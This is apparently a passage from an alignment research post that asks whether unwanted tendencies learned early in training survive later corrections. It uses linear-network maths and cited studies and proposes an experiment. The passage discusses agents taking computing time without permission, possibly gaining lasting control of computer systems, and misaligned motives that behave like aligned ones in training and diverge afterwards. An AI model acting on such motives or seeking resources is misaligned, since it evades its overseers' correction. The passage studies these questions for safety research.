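$$\frac{dK}{dt}=-2K(K-E)\qquad\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=2E(K-E)$$

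if the network trains only on the corrections. The product $KE$ stays constant, because one factor shrinks at the same relative rate as the other grows. If $K$ starts at 10 and $E$ at 0.01, both end at about 0.32. The shared tendency has almost gone, and the exception has barely formed. In a network with one layer, both would end at about 5.

If the training data also includes examples without the marker that still call for a strength of 10, the network can fit everything only if $K$ is 10 and $E$ is 10. In the long run, the tendency therefore survives in full, and an exception hides it whenever the marker is present. Similarly, Dubiński and colleagues found that a later block of good examples weakened a model's misbehaviour more than mixing good and bad examples did. However, their bad examples rewarded the misbehaviour directly, while in the argument about shared tendencies, ordinary tasks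 would reward it.

The argument is most convincing for a tendency that many tasks share. Replaying old tasks to prevent forgetting would also protect any unwanted tendency that those tasks reward. Training only on corrections would weaken the tendency, but the model might then do worse on all the tasks the tendency had helped with, and it would relearn the tendency when ordinary training resumed.

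Developers may still be able to remove such a tendency, because it can be useful without being necessary. An agent that needs more computing time could ask for it instead of taking it without permission. If asking earns as much reward, the agent loses none by giving up the other method. In Geodesic's model, though, whichever method was already more common would stay more common if the rewards were equal, so the developer would have to make the unwanted one earn less.

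### What later training leaves untested

A tendency can also survive because later training never tests it, as the music-only feature did during chemistry training. Whole policies can survive or disappear in much the same way. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that begins as a mixture of two policies. Reinforcement learning on one set of questions raised accuracy on that set but cut it to 0% on a second set, although the underlying questions were the same. Training on the second set had the opposite effect. In both cases the rewarded policy took over, including its behavior on questions that the reward never covered.

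The model could apparently still answer both sets, since training had selected a policy without destroying a skill. Geodesic's toy version shows why such a problem is hard to see. It gives a model an aligned motive and a misaligned one, which produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs with different mixtures of the two learn at exactly the same rate, and how the model behaves in new situations depends only on which motive was more common at the start. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise stresses that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also acknowledges that behavioral selection models leave out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

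A tendency to seek resources could plausibly survive in this way. Training might reward an agent for using the computing time it is given, and corrections might penalise it for taking more, but neither might include a case where it could gain lasting control of a computer system. Its behaviour in that case would depend on how it had generalised from the others.

Untested tendencies may also fade. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that an AI that pursues reward only as a means to some later goal might never need to do anything but pursue reward during training. The rest of its motivation could then fade from disuse. In the linear network, weight decay would shrink an unused mode exponentially, regardless of its age. We don't know whether the same happens to an unused motive in a language model. If the motive uses features that other tasks also need, weight decay won't remove those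 features.

*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can train a model to use different strategies for different problems, choosing from those it saw in pretraining, instead of using one for everything. Early learning still matters because pretraining supplies the strategies, but the most widely applicable strategy doesn't automatically replace the others. *The behavioral selection model* itself acknowledges that a few specialised motives might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

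The argument applies equally to tendencies that developers want. OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train honesty, openness to correction and similar traits on realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. It found evidence that these traits can carry over to other settings. Varied training might therefore spread good habits as well as bad ones, but this evidence doesn't show how well either would survive training that rewarded the opposite.

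### An experiment to separate the causes

A shared tendency might persist because the network learned it early, because it is still useful, or because later data don't test it. These causes occur together in ordinary training, so we can learn little about which is responsible from the fact that a broad tendency survived. Researchers could separate them by teaching small language models harmless invented habits, such as checking a particular file before starting work, and randomly assigning the habits to conditions.

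The researchers would reward some habits only near the beginning of training and others only near the end, with the same number of examples and the same learning rate. Within each group, they would reward some habits on one kind of task and others on a hundred kinds, again with equal numbers of examples. They would then train the network to drop the habits, varying whether other tasks in the mixture still reward the habit or neither reward nor penalize it. They would also vary whether the corrections cover all the tasks or only half.

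Habits learned early would still be followed by more training than habits learned late. To allow for this, the researchers would need to run two versions of the experiment, one starting the corrections at the same point in training for every habit and the other starting them at the same interval after each habit was last useful. They would measure how many updates it took to cut each habit to a tenth of its original rate, how often it appeared on tasks that the corrections left out, and how fast it returned compared with how fast a model that had never had it would learn it. They would also check how much the corrections harmed the model's other abilities.

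| Possible cause | What the experiment would show |
|---|---|
| The network learned it early | Early habits outlast late ones even when nothing rewards them any longer and the corrections cover every task |
| It is still useful | Habits persist when other tasks still reward them, whenever the network learned them |
| Later data leave it untested | Habits persist only on tasks that the corrections leave out |

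The full argument about shared tendencies leads to the stronger prediction that early habits that helped on a hundred kinds of task should outlast those that helped on one, even after both have stopped helping on any task. If wider use makes a habit stronger, the linear calculation suggests the reverse, at least while the habit is losing the first nine-tenths of its strength.

No one appears to have run this experiment, although several groups have run parts of it. Lu and colleagues varied only the order of training, but they did so near the end of pretraining and did not study a tendency shared by many tasks. Jain and colleagues varied early practice of a skill, but not the number of tasks that used it. Soligo and colleagues compared a broad tendency with a narrow one, but did not test which was harder to correct.

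Geodesic has proposed two further experiments that would come closer to testing this. One would give a model a trait that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling bugs in code "goblins", and check whether the trait survives reinforcement learning and how its survival depends on how common it was beforehand. The other would place the trait on a different kind of task from the ones used in training, and check whether it persists there. Both would test whether a trait survives when training doesn't directly oppose it. They would still need a condition that penalises the trait, and another that varies how many tasks had rewarded it.
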